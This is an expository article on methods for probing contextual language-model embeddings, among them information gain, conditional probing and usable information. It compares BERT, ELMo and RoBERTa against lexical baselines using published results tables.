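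To build the baseline, Pimentel and colleagues apply what they call a control function, *c*, to the contextual embedding. Their type-level control functions work out which word the vector belongs to and then look up a fixed vector for that word, so that nothing about the sentence remains. The information gain is the extra uncertainty that this leaves:

gain = H(*T* | *c*(*R*)) − H(*T* | *R*)

Suppose that one token in ten is a word like "love", which is a noun half the time and a verb the other half, and that every other word always has the same tag. Knowing only the word leaves, on average, 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 bits of uncertainty about the tag. If the sentence always determines the tag, the gain is 0.1 bits.

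### Why the true gain cannot be negative

The argument relies on the data-processing inequality, a standard theorem of information theory. Under this theorem, processing a variable cannot increase the information it contains about something else.

Pimentel and colleagues first assume that no two tokens ever receive exactly the same contextual embedding. Some function therefore maps each embedding back to its word, even if nobody knows how to compute it. The baseline's vector depends only on the word, so it is also a function of the contextual embedding. By the data-processing inequality, it can't contain more information about the label than that embedding does.

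The assumption is plausible because there are far more possible vectors than sentences, though it doesn't account for the limited precision of numbers in a computer. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues proved a version of it for models like GPT, which process text from left to right, in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025). If the initial weights are random and training is of the usual kind, the probability that two different texts give the same vector for their last token is zero. They also compared the vectors of 100,000 texts, about five billion pairs, and found no identical vectors.

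Coarse rounding can break the assumption. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) reports some identical vectors after rounding to 4 bits, mostly in the deeper layers, but none at 8 bits or in full precision. The 2025 proof also doesn't cover BERT, which uses the words on both sides of a given word. In a left-to-right model, a word's vector depends only on the text up to that word, so it can't identify the whole sentence.

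### The measurements

Nobody can compute the true uncertainties, so Pimentel and colleagues estimated them from the losses of trained probes. A probe's expected loss on new text is never lower than the true uncertainty, so for each estimate they trained 50 neural networks with different settings and kept the one that did best on validation text.

The two main baselines were fastText, a set of non-contextual embeddings trained separately for each language, and one-hot vectors, which only identify the word. In practice, the one-hot baseline started each word type with a random vector, and these vectors were trained along with the probe.

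The table shows, in bits, how much uncertainty remains about a word's part of speech. Each gain is a percentage of the original entropy, H(*T*).

| Language | BERT | fastText | One-hot | Gain over fastText | Gain over one-hot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.80 | −2.0% | 14.0% |
| Czech | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.35 | 0.5% | 7.6% |
| English | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 4.4% | 11.4% |
| Finnish | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.80 | −2.0% | 17.1% |
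| Indonesian | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.64 | −0.8% | 8.0% |
| Korean | 0.33 | 0.60 | 1.15 | 8.8% | 27.0% |
| Marathi | 0.76 | 0.90 | 1.49 | 4.4% | 23.2% |
| Tamil | 0.58 | 0.47 | 1.57 | −3.5% | 31.4% |
| Telugu | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.93 | −0.1% | 18.6% |
| Turkish | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.88 | −4.2% | 17.1% |
| Urdu | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 2.8% | 6.9% |

BERT has a positive gain over one-hot vectors in all eleven languages, but over fastText in only five. The pattern in accuracy is much the same. In Finnish, the probes tagged 95% of tokens correctly with BERT, 96% with fastText and 82% with one-hot vectors.

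BERT did better than both baselines on dependency labels in every language. Its largest gain over fastText was in English, where the remaining uncertainty fell from 1.00 to 0.45 bits, a gain of 12.2%. In the other languages, the gains ranged from 1.2% in Turkish to 8.7% in Korean.

Pimentel and colleagues concluded that multilingual BERT does not seem to encode much more about syntax than a simple baseline, but their percentages make the gains look small because the denominator includes all the uncertainty that the word alone removes. BERT removes 41% of the uncertainty that fastText leaves about English parts of speech (0.16 of 0.39 bits) and 55% of what it leaves about English dependency labels.

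The gains also depend on how much the task relies on the rest of the sentence. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) found that a lookup table of training labels gave the correct part of speech for 83% to 87% of tokens in Basque, English, Finnish and Turkish, and for 72% in Marathi. It gave the correct dependency label 58% to 68% of the time.

They therefore tried full dependency parsing, in which the probe must find the word that each word in the sentence depends on. They scored each set of vectors from 0 to 1, giving higher scores to vectors that let simple probes parse accurately. BERT scored 0.57 in English, compared with 0.40 for fastText, and 0.51 in Finnish, compared with 0.38. In Marathi, however, fastText scored 0.27 and BERT 0.25. The Finnish scores show that the negative Finnish result for parts of speech doesn't extend to Finnish syntax in general.

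The later study *Morphosyntactic probing of multilingual BERT models* (2023), which covers 247 tasks in 42 languages, also finds that information about simpler grammatical properties is mainly in the target word, not in the words around it.

### Where the negative gains come from

A probe's loss overstates the true uncertainty by the probe's shortfall from the best possible predictions. Subtracting one loss from another therefore gives:

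estimated gain = true gain + baseline probe's shortfall − contextual probe's shortfall

The estimated gain is negative when the BERT probe's shortfall from its ideal is larger than the true gain and the fastText probe's shortfall combined. In Finnish the estimate is −0.06 bits. If the true gain is at least zero, the BERT probe's shortfall must be at least 0.06 bits larger than the fastText probe's. By the same reasoning, the difference in Turkish is at least 0.13 bits.

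Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to the limited training data. A contextual embedding may determine its word, but the probe has to learn how to recover what it needs from a vector that changes with every sentence. This can't fully explain which languages have negative gains, since Marathi had only 2,997 training tokens and a positive gain, while Finnish had more than 160,000 and a negative one. (The Marathi estimate is less certain, because it comes from only 412 test tokens.)

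The choice of vectors may also have favoured fastText. Each set of fastText embeddings was for a single language, while multilingual BERT uses one network and one word-piece vocabulary for all its languages. Pimentel and colleagues also used only BERT's output layer, although other studies had found useful syntactic information in the middle layers. They didn't test BERT's own embedding layer (layer 0), which might also have done worse than fastText, so a negative gain doesn't show that the contextual layers lost information about parts of speech.

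#### Words missing from the training labels

The difference between the two baselines comes largely from unfamiliar words. A probe on one-hot vectors learns each word's tag from labelled examples and can only guess the tag of a new word. FastText learns from unlabelled text and, like ELMo's layer 0, uses a word's spelling. In Finnish, for example, many nouns take the ending "-ssa", as in "talossa" ("in the house"). A fastText vector for an unfamiliar noun with this ending can resemble the vectors of nouns the probe has already learned to tag.

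Finnish words have many inflected forms, so the labelled text will miss more of them than it would in English. This probably explains much of the difference between 0.19 bits for fastText and 0.80 for one-hot vectors.

The fastText result also limits how much of BERT's gain over one-hot vectors can come from context. A fastText vector depends only on the word, so knowing a Finnish word leaves at most about 0.19 bits of uncertainty about its tag, and the sentence can't remove more than that. The estimated gain over one-hot vectors is 0.54 bits, so at least 0.35 bits must come from the one-hot probe's failure to learn how Finnish words relate to their tags. By the same reasoning, the one-hot gain is too large to come entirely from context in eight of the eleven languages, although in English the excess is only 0.02 bits.

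If every word has its own vector, fastText, one-hot and fixed random vectors all contain the same information about a word's tag, because each vector identifies the word. The results differ because probes learn more of that information from some vectors than from others. With fixed random vectors, 0.87 bits of uncertainty about the tag remained in Finnish. The change of sign between fastText and one-hot vectors comes entirely from this difference in learning, so a study that reports only one of these two baselines could reach the opposite conclusion from a study that reports only the other.

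### What a perfect probe would measure

Pimentel and colleagues then considered what would happen if the probes had no shortfall at all. If every embedding is unique, a sentence's embeddings determine the sentence, just as the sentence determines its embeddings. The two must contain the same information about the labels. The true gain over word identity is then:

gain = H(*T* | word) − H(*T* | sentence)

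BERT no longer appears in the formula, which now measures how much more a sentence reveals about a word's tag than the word alone does. That is a fact about the language, such as Finnish or English. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that, on this definition, looking for syntax in contextual embeddings makes no sense, because the answer is known in advance.

Nikolaou and colleagues' proof also covers models with random weights, so a perfect probe would find as much information before training as after it. The earlier comparisons with untrained encoders show that real probes do better on trained models, and this difference must come from how the information is arranged.

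Nikolaou and colleagues also reconstructed 100 texts of 20 tokens each from the internal vectors of GPT-2 Small without error. Their method runs the model on one candidate token after another until the resulting vector matches. An ordinary probe can't rerun the model, because it has only the vectors and some labels. Nikolaou and colleagues write that when a probe fails, it is not because the information is missing. A failed probe can still show that the information is hard to extract.

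No representation can contain more information about a label than the input does. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) uses this data-processing bound to estimate a ceiling for probe scores from the full input.

### Whether information has to be easy to extract

Hewitt and colleagues accepted the mathematics but replied that probing should not try to estimate mutual information. They compared an encrypted document with its readable version. Both contain the same information about the document's topic, because mutual information does not account for the work of decrypting, but almost any reader would find the readable version more useful. Similarly, a list that gives every sentence its own number contains as much information about syntax as BERT's embeddings do, yet no simple probe could tag words from the numbers. On this view, a language model is useful because its computation makes properties easier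 to predict, and probing should measure how much easier.

The measurements remain valid despite this reply. Hewitt and colleagues point out that the 2020 study follows the usual procedure of training two probes and subtracting one score from the other. The results are therefore evidence of which vectors a probe could learn from more easily, even if they are poor estimates of the true gain. For Finnish parts of speech, fastText was slightly easier to learn from than multilingual BERT's output layer.

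Pimentel and colleagues had already conceded that ease of extraction was worth studying. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021) went further in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, writing that the earlier analysis had not properly accounted for the amount of data. They noted that nobody would need a pretrained model if data and computation were unlimited.

Their alternative measures how much a vector helps a learner who has seen only a certain number of labelled examples. Unlike mutual information, this quantity can be negative, because a learner may draw the wrong lesson from the evidence. Suppose that two fair coins land independently, but an observer believes that they match two times out of three. Before seeing the first coin, the observer gives each side of the second a probability of 1/2, at a cost of 1 bit. After seeing it, the observer gives the matching side 2/3 and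 the other side 1/3. Each outcome still happens half the time, so the average cost is:

½ log₂(3/2) + ½ log₂ 3 ≈ 1.08 bits

Seeing the first coin made the observer's predictions about 0.08 bits worse. The data-processing inequality doesn't hold for this measure either, so a model's computation can increase the information available to a learner.

Pimentel and Cotterell trained probes on increasing amounts of data in English, Basque, Marathi and Turkish, starting from one labelled example. For parts of speech, random vectors were much harder to learn from than fastText at first, but came close to it with enough data, most clearly in English. The theory predicts this for two sets of vectors that both identify the word. Multilingual BERT was about as informative as fastText in the other three languages. In English, ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, made the information easiest to extract.

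With very few examples of dependency labels, information was negative for the BERT-like models and positive for fastText. Pimentel and Cotterell explain that a large vector gives the probe many ways to fit a handful of examples by accident. The amount of labelled data can therefore reverse a ranking, as it did for Zhang and Bowman.

To measure how easily a property can be extracted, researchers still have to specify what extracts it. Pimentel and Cotterell limit the learner's data. Hewitt and colleagues limit the probe to a chosen family of functions and measure the information usable by that family. Hewitt and colleagues treat the family as a hypothesis about how the model encodes a property, and do not claim that any one family is correct.

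Research on how networks compute their answers has a similar problem. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, including Pimentel, 2025) studies causal abstraction, which tests whether a network implements a given algorithm by matching the network's internal vectors to the algorithm's steps. It proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if the matching function is unrestricted. In one experiment, even language models with random weights, which cannot do the task, matched the algorithm perfectly. Allowing only linear functions avoids this result but assumes that the network encodes information linearly. Sutter and colleagues found no principled way to balance the function's complexity against its accuracy, and *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) still describes the preference for simple probes as disputed.

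## Giving the probe both the word and its contextual vector

Pimentel and colleagues got a negative gain for Finnish because they trained one probe on fastText and another on BERT, then subtracted one result from the other. With subtraction, any information missing from the contextual vector counts against it, even if the word already supplies that information. Hewitt and colleagues proposed conditional probing to avoid this penalty. They give the probe both the word's non-contextual embedding and its contextual vector, and measure how much better the probe does than with the non-contextual embedding alone. In ELMo and RoBERTa, this removed much of the apparent loss of part-of-speech information in the deeper layers.

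### An example with 100 tokens

Suppose a probe is given only the word and tags 90 of 100 tokens correctly. It gives each word its usual tag, which is wrong for the other 10 tokens, such as "blind" used as a verb. Suppose also that a contextual vector encodes the correct tag for those 10 tokens and is all zeros for the other 90. A probe given only this vector tags the 10 correctly, but it can only predict the most common tag for the other 90. That prediction is correct for 30 of them, so the probe tags 40 tokens correctly in total.

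score gap = 40 − 90 = −50

gain with both inputs = 100 − 90 = 10

The vector contains all the information about part of speech that the word lacks, even though the score gap makes it seem to contain far less than the word does. Even a linear probe can tag all 100 tokens correctly when given both, because it adds up the evidence from each input. A vector of zeros leaves the word's usual tag in place, and for an exception the vector can add enough to the correct tag's score to outweigh the usual one.

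### The procedure

Hewitt and colleagues train two probes of the same kind. One receives the embedding *B* joined end to end with the contextual vector *R*, and the other receives *B* joined to zeros:

conditional gain = score on [*B*; *R*] − score on [*B*; 0]

The zeros keep the two inputs the same length. Any other constant would work, and researchers can also train the baseline probe on *B* alone.

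Tenney and colleagues had made much the same comparison for CoVe in 2019. Hewitt and colleagues compared a model's layers one at a time and worked out what the comparison estimates.

### Usable information

The theory comes from Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. A researcher first chooses a family of probes, *V*, such as all linear probes. The uncertainty about a label *Y* that remains after seeing *R* is the lowest average loss that any probe in the family can reach, and usable information is the reduction in uncertainty that *R* brings:

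H_V(*Y* | *R*) = lowest average of −log₂ P(*Y* | *R*) over the probes in *V*

I_V(*R* → *Y*) = H_V(*Y*) − H_V(*Y* | *R*)

If *V* contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information. With a smaller family, the two can differ widely. For example, a family of ordinary text classifiers could extract almost nothing about the encrypted document's topic before decryption and a good deal after it, so decryption creates usable information without changing mutual information.

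Suppose a vector holds two numbers, each independently 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the label is whether they differ. The vector determines the label, so their mutual information is 1 bit. A linear probe can do no better than give each answer a probability of 1/2, so the information usable by linear probes is 0. If a model adds a third number to the vector that is 1 when the first two differ and 0 otherwise, the usable information rises to 1 bit. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the general point that a highly nonlinear encoding can have high mutual information with a label but low usable information.

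Hewitt and colleagues extended the definition to two inputs. If the score is the negative of the average loss, conditional probing estimates:

I_V(*R* → *Y* | *B*) = H_V(*Y* | *B*) − H_V(*Y* | *B*, *R*)

The theory requires a family whose members can ignore an input, as a linear probe does when it sets the input's weights to zero. An extra input then can't raise the lowest achievable loss, so the conditional gain is never negative. It is also never smaller than the result of subtraction:

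conditional gain − subtraction = H_V(*Y* | *R*) − H_V(*Y* | *B*, *R*)

The right-hand side is how much the word still helps a probe that already has the contextual vector. It is zero for a perfect, unrestricted probe, because such a probe could recover the word from the vector. Pimentel and colleagues' information gain is therefore a conditional quantity in theory, although they estimated it by subtraction. If the Finnish probe had received both BERT's vector and the fastText vector, only imperfect fitting could have made the gain negative.

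A positive result from subtraction is safer. In *Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) trained linear probes to predict how strongly audiobook readers emphasised each word, on a three-level scale. The probes were correct for 66.7% of words on a contextual layer of Qwen3.8 27B and 62.9% on its embedding layer. With well-fitted probes, using both the word and its contextual vector as input could not reduce this 3.8-point gain. But the gain doesn't show that a pretrained model is needed, because a larger classifier that processed each sentence as a sequence of random word vectors scored 66.6%.

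### ELMo and RoBERTa, layer by layer

Hewitt and colleagues used linear probes on English text, with each model's embedding layer as the baseline. For sentiment, a property of the whole sentence, they averaged the vectors of all the words in the sentence. The table gives the information gained, in bits, over ELMo's embedding layer.

| Task | Subtraction, layer 1 | Subtraction, layer 2 | Conditional, layer 1 | Conditional, layer 2 |
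|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, universal tags | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Part of speech, English tags | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Dependency labels | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Named entities | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

The second layer was more selective, so Hewitt and Liang suspected that the first layer led in tagging because a probe can read the word more easily there. Conditioning removes this advantage by giving both probes the word. The first layer's lead on universal tags then shrinks from 0.04 to 0.02 bits, so the suspicion was about half right. On dependency labels the lead shrinks proportionally less, from 0.18 to 0.13 bits.

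RoBERTa has 12 contextual layers, and the two methods diverge more as depth increases. The gains below come from the probes' losses.

| Task | Method | Layer 1 | Layer 4 | Layer 8 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, universal tags | Subtraction | 0.191 | 0.219 | 0.207 | 0.175 |
| | Conditional | 0.194 | 0.226 | 0.227 | 0.219 |
| Dependency labels | Subtraction | 0.641 | 0.841 | 0.835 | 0.722 |
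| | Conditional | 0.703 | 0.873 | 0.868 | 0.784 |
| Named entities | Subtraction | 0.175 | 0.224 | 0.223 | 0.200 |
| | Conditional | 0.181 | 0.227 | 0.220 | 0.206 |
| Sentiment | Subtraction | −0.002 | 0.098 | 0.176 | 0.060 |
| | Conditional | 0.006 | 0.090 | 0.177 | 0.076 |

Part-of-speech information falls by a fifth between layers 4 and 12 when measured by subtraction, but by only about 4% from its peak at layer 8 when measured by conditioning. The difference is the information that the word itself can supply. Adding the embedding lowers the probe's loss by 0.008 bits at layer 4 and by 0.045 bits at layer 12. Hewitt and colleagues conclude that the deeper layers keep the part-of-speech information that the embedding layer lacks, but gradually lose the information that the embedding layer already provides.

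Adding the word to the probe's input has little effect on accuracy. Between layers 4 and 12, accuracy drops from 97.6% to 96.9% for the probe on the contextual vector alone, and from 97.7% to 97.5% for the probe with both inputs. Because the decline is small even for the first probe, conditioning on the word mainly changes how one interprets the decline.

Conditioning doesn't change the pattern across layers for entities and sentiment. Both kinds of gain on sentiment peak at layer 7 and then fall steeply, so the top layers seem to have lost sentiment information that the words can't replace. At layer 12, adding the embedding removes 28% of the remaining loss on part of speech, 9% on dependency labels and about 3% on entities and sentiment.

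Subtracting the lexical baseline's score should most disadvantage the layers where the word is hard to decode. In large language models, these may be nearer the middle, where *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that linear probes have the most difficulty identifying the token.

### Common tags and exceptions

The invented example suggests that deeper layers should be especially good at the exceptions. *Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models?* (Kunz and Kuhlmann, 2022) tested this by scoring tokens with the word's most frequent tag separately from tokens with any other tag. It probed monolingual BERT models for seven languages, using small networks and 1,000 sentences per language. The table gives the layer with the largest gain.

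| Tokens | Method | English | Average of seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent tag | Subtraction | 4 | 3.6 |
| | Conditional | 10 | 7.3 |
| Other tags | Subtraction | 7 | 6.1 |
| | Conditional | 8 | 7.6 |

The conditional gain generally peaks in deeper layers, as Hewitt and colleagues found. But most of the shift is in the common tags, whose peak moves by 3.7 layers on average, compared with 1.4 for the exceptions. In five of the seven models, including the English one, the gain on the exceptions falls faster with depth than the gain on common tags.

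A likely reason is that a probe with both inputs can take a word's usual tag from the embedding at any depth, so it still scores well on tokens with that tag even if the contextual vector has lost it. Because most tokens have their word's usual tag, the overall curve can look flat while information about the exceptions declines. This weakens the general claim that context-dependent information survives, but less for RoBERTa, where the probe with both inputs loses only 0.2 points of accuracy by the top layer. The embedding layer alone gets about 9% of tokens wrong, so losses among those tokens must be small unless improvements on others offset them.

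Kunz and Kuhlmann also changed the baseline from the embedding layer to the layer directly below:

local gain at layer *l* = score on [layer *l*; layer *l* − 1] − score on layer *l* − 1

By this measure, the largest gains in tagging came in the first two or three layers. The first three layers accounted for about 76% of the sum of positive gains across all 12 layers, both for common tags and for exceptions. The share was 67% for finding a word's head (the word it depends on) and 61% for the harder task of finding the head of that head.

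The middle layers therefore hold the most information about these properties, but most of it first appears in much earlier layers. Kunz and Kuhlmann infer that the most helpful features are surprisingly shallow. This fits the edge probing finding that adding one or two neighbouring words to a lexical baseline closes most of the gap between it and contextual vectors. But the details varied so much between the seven models that Kunz and Kuhlmann question how general any such ordering of layers is.

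### How the choice of probe changes the answer

A conditional gain means that the chosen family of probes can predict the label better from the word and the vector together than from the word alone, but the vector may not identify the label by itself. Suppose that a contextual vector holds a single number, which is 1 when a word has the less common of its two tags and 0 otherwise. On its own, this number hardly helps to tell nouns from verbs, but together with the word, it determines the tag. *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) separates such synergistic information, which appears only when two sources are combined, from the information unique to each source, whereas a conditional gain mixes the two.

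A linear probe would miss this kind of synergy. The number would have to raise the score for "verb" when the word is usually a noun, and for "noun" when it is usually a verb. A linear probe gives the number one fixed weight per tag, so it can't do both. Hewitt and colleagues' results with linear probes could therefore understate what context adds to the word.

*How High Is 0.6?* used linear probes on a network trained on the moves of the board game Othello to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. The baseline was a record of where players had placed discs, without the later flips that change a disc's colour. The baseline scored 76.8%, the network's vector 74.5% and the two together 76.7%. Subtracting the baseline's score from the vector's again gives a negative number, but here the vector added nothing to the baseline that a linear probe could use.

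When the labels changed from "black" and "white" to "mine" and "theirs", from the point of view of the player about to move, the baseline scored 80.8% and the two inputs together scored 98.9%. A disc's colour follows from whose turn it is and whose disc it is, but a linear probe can't combine these facts, because doing so is like deciding whether two numbers differ. A nonlinear probe on the network's vector reached 89.2% on the colours, so the information was in the network, and the linear probe failed on colours because of how the network encodes it.

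### The choice of baseline

The gain also depends on what the baseline contains. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) predicted whether a model would answer correctly and scored the predictions by AUROC, the probability that a predictor ranks a random correct case above a random incorrect one. Adding the model's internal vectors to a baseline of its output probabilities brought a large gain. When the baseline also included features of the question, the gain shrank to about 0.05. Similarly, conditioning on RoBERTa's embedding layer removes only what a probe can learn from that layer. Better word vectors might supply more, which would remove some of the gain credited to context.

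A vector that predicts well by itself may add very little to a baseline. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) tested error detection on answers from two models, Qwen and Llama. Internal vectors alone worked better on questions about whether an identifier exists in a knowledge base than on multiple-choice questions. But Qwen's vectors raised the baseline's AUROC by 0.0016 on the identifier questions, compared with 0.0289 on multiple choice. The identifier's name alone gave an AUROC of 0.9826, which left almost no room for improvement. For this reason, *How High Is 0.6?* divides conditional gains by the headroom.

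### Fitting a larger input

The best probe in the family never does worse with an extra input, but training may not find that probe. In ELMo's first layer, the conditional gain on sentiment is 0.17 bits, slightly below the 0.18 from subtraction, although in theory it cannot be lower. In RoBERTa, adding the embedding raises the loss on sentiment from 0.545 to 0.549 at layer 4, and on entities from 0.168 to 0.171 at layer 8. Differences of a few thousandths of a bit in these results are therefore too small to interpret.

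The joined input gives the probe more weights to fit. RoBERTa's vectors have 768 numbers each, so with 17 tags a linear probe has 13,056 weights for the word and another 13,056 for the contextual vector. Padding the baseline's input with zeros makes it as long as the joined input but doesn't give the probe the same capacity, because weights on zeros can't affect a prediction. Xu and colleagues prove that usable information can be estimated reliably from a sample, but their error bound grows with the complexity of the probe family and shrinks only as the number of examples increases.

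The problem is worse when one input is much larger than the other. *Operational Proto-Introspection* first combined 24,576 numbers from the model with a handful of surface features. On one set of questions, the surface features received 0.011% of the weight, and the combined probe scored like a probe on the model's vectors alone. To fix this, the paper compressed only the model's vectors before adding the surface features. Small samples add uncertainty. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) predicted when a model's answers were sensitive to shortcuts in physics problems. Adding internal vectors to a combined baseline raised its AUROC from 0.705 to 0.772, but the 95% interval for the gain ran from −0.001 to 0.137.

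### Learned context and use by the model

Hewitt and colleagues did not run their comparison on an untrained encoder, so their results show that the vector adds usable information but not how much of that information depends on what the model learned.

A gain also doesn't show that the model uses the information, a limit that applies to all probing. In *Conditional Probing and Usable Information*, Hewitt accepts this limit but argues that easily extractable information still matters, because developers adapt one pretrained network to many tasks and may never use its original predictions. On this view, a network counts as knowing whatever it makes easier to predict. This standard is reasonable for choosing a layer to build on, but explaining why a model produced a particular word requires evidence that the probed property affected the prediction.

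## Tests that fix the word and change its surroundings

When a contextual vector beats the lexical baseline, information from outside the word has helped, but the score gap doesn't show what kind. The vector might encode sentence structure, such as the fact that "judge" is the object of "questioned", or it might only encode which words are nearby, leaving the probe to work out the label from them. To separate these explanations, researchers have controlled the sentences so that the probed word provides no clue to the label or the words around it lose their meaning.

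### Reading one word's properties from another

Klafka and Ettinger (2020), in *Spying on your neighbors*, asked what the vector for one word reveals about another word in the sentence. In "The lawyer questioned the judge", for example, a probe might have to predict whether the subject is singular or plural from the vector for "questioned" alone. All the sentences had the same five-word pattern, and each position had its own probe.

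For nouns, the tests covered number, gender and animacy (whether the noun names a living thing). For verbs, they covered tense, whether the verb describes a change or a state, and whether its object can also serve as its subject, as in "the warden melted the ice" and "the ice melted". Every question had two equally common answers, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

The design works only if no other word indicates the answer on its own. English present-tense verbs agree in number with their subject ("questions" or "question"), so Klafka and Ettinger used past-tense verbs in every task except tense, where all the subjects were singular. As a check, they ran the probes on GloVe vectors for each position, and the probes did well on the target word but were at chance on every other word. If a contextual model's probe scores above 50% on another word, the information must therefore come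 from context. GPT provided a second check. It processes text from left to right, so its probes should be at chance on every word before the target, and they were.

Klafka and Ettinger probed the final layers of BERT-base and GPT and the second contextual layer of ELMo.

| Property of the subject | BERT | ELMo | GPT, from the subject onwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | Strong on all words, weaker on the object noun | Strong on all words, weaker on the object noun | Near-perfect |
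| Gender | Near-perfect on the subject, about 75% on other words | Weak on the subject and its "the", strong on later words | Near-perfect |
| Animacy | Strong on all words, weaker on the object noun | Strong on all words, weaker on the object noun | Near-perfect, except on the subject itself |

GPT's vectors for the verb and the object contained more information about the subject's animacy than its vector for the subject did. Its vector for the object also contained more information about the subject than about the object. A contextual vector can therefore be a poor source of information about its own word, and conditional probing allows for this.

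To test whether the pattern depended on the words being close together, Klafka and Ettinger lengthened the sentences, as in "The lawyer who was hungry found the angry and competent judge". The pattern hardly changed, except that ELMo's vector for the object noun contained much less information about the subject's number.

The probe could still have succeeded by recognising the subject. If the vector for "questioned" reveals that the subject is "lawyer", a probe that has learned from its training labels that lawyers are animate can answer correctly. Each task had 100 target words, and each word appeared in about 40 of the 4,000 training sentences. Klafka and Ettinger therefore trained another probe to pick out the subject from 30 nouns. It did far better than chance on BERT's vectors at every position but still made many mistakes, and they concluded that the models encode general features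 more robustly than word identity. Those mistakes don't rule out recognition, because a probe that confuses "lawyer" with "doctor" will still get the animacy right.

*Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) includes a more direct check on BERT and the 1.3-billion-parameter Sheared-Llama. When the labels were random, probes scored well on the target word's vector but at chance on the vectors of the other words. The neighbours' vectors evidently didn't identify the target well enough for the probes to predict its label. Klafka and Ettinger's identity probe may have done better because it had to distinguish only 30 words.

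Neither check shows how much the scores depend on training. Klafka and Ettinger didn't test an untrained encoder, and Zhang and Bowman had found that probes identify neighbouring words better from untrained networks than from trained ones. A network with random weights might therefore produce some of the near-perfect scores. BERT's weakness on gender is harder to explain this way, since there is no obvious reason why random mixing would pass on number but lose gender.

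The control also makes the sentences less natural. The animacy task needed implausible ones, such as "The car betrayed the judge". All the nouns and verbs had to be single entries in every model's vocabulary, which excludes rarer words.

### Naming the neighbouring words

Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020) measured how precisely a probe could identify a word's neighbours in ordinary text from the word's vector. The probe, a network with 64 hidden units, had to name the word at a given distance from the probed word, choosing from 8,282 word types. They trained it on 43,124 examples from the English Web Treebank, which contains web text annotated for grammar. The table gives the percentage of words it named correctly.

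| Word to name | ELMo, embedding layer | ELMo, first contextual layer | ELMo, second contextual layer | BERT-base, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The probed word | 85.0 | 81.5 | 72.9 | 84.8 |
| Next word | 12.1 | 43.7 | 33.7 | 62.3 |
| Previous word | 11.3 | 43.9 | 34.9 | 51.2 |
| Two words away | 7.6 | 21.5 | 15.9 | 24.2 |
| Three words away | 5.6 | 12.8 | 10.1 | 14.7 |

The embedding layer's scores are a lexical baseline for this task. They are above zero because some words often occur together, as "of" and "the" do. BERT's scores are much higher. They understate what a probe could use, because for many tasks a similar word helps almost as much as the right one.

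Kunz and Kuhlmann proposed the context-only hypothesis that probes learn their tasks using only the identities of neighbouring words. They argued that a study must reject this hypothesis before claiming to have found linguistic structure, and that none of the usual baselines can rule it out. The lexical baseline contains no information about neighbours, so contextual vectors would beat it even if the hypothesis were true. An untrained encoder does contain such information, but a trained model might beat it merely by compressing that information into a form the probe can use more easily.

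They offered another explanation for the order in which linguistic properties seem to emerge across BERT's layers. The next and previous words are easiest to identify from layers 3 and 2, while words two and three positions away are easiest to identify from layers 6 and 5. Part of speech depends mostly on the immediate neighbours, and syntactic relations often depend on more distant words. So part of speech could peak earlier simply because the lower layers record the nearest words best.

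Kunz and Kuhlmann found that a word's vector contains information about its neighbours, but they didn't test whether probes for grammar rely on that information. In the edge probing study, a probe that used only a few neighbouring words did much worse than ELMo on long dependencies, which is evidence that the nearest words don't explain everything. The hypothesis that probes rely on surrounding words is much harder to reject if it includes every word in the sentence, because a powerful enough probe could work out the structure from the words and their order.

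#### Small probes and small training sets

Restricting the probe to few training examples does not necessarily solve this problem. When Kunz and Kuhlmann probed for dependency labels, BERT's embedding layer scored higher than layer 6 with up to 1,024 training examples, and layer 6 took the lead only with more. If contextual vectors already contained the structure, their lead should have been greatest when examples were scarce. An informal look at the errors suggested that probes on the embedding layer learned easy cases faster, such as the link between "the" and its noun.

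In ELMo, part of the difference came from vector length, because the embedding layer's vectors are half as long as those of the contextual layers. When Kunz and Kuhlmann joined each embedding to a copy of itself, which adds no information, the embedding layer beat the first contextual layer on training sets of up to 2,048 examples. With all the training data, the copy raised the baseline only from 72.7% to 72.9%, well below the contextual layer's 85.7%. When data are scarce, a lexical baseline can therefore be misleadingly weak if its vectors are shorter than those of the layer it is compared with.

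Kunz and Kuhlmann concluded that a probe's score shows how much a vector's features help in learning a task. On this reading, a high score for BERT on dependency labels means that the labels are easier to learn from its vectors than from word embeddings, but not necessarily that BERT represents dependencies.

### A bag of words as the baseline

One way to measure how much neighbouring words help is to give them to the baseline too. *Quantifying the Contextualization of Word Representations with Semantic Class Probing* did this with 34 semantic classes in Wikipedia text. For example, "Apple" is an organisation in "Apple stock rises" and a food in "Apple juice is healthy". The baseline is a bag of words that averages the non-contextual embeddings of all the words in the sentence.

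| Input to the probe | F1 |
|---|---|
| Average of random word vectors | 0.63 |
| Average of BERT's word-piece embeddings | 0.67 |
| Average of fastText vectors | 0.71 |
| BERT, first contextual layer | 0.65 |
| BERT, top layer | 0.83 |

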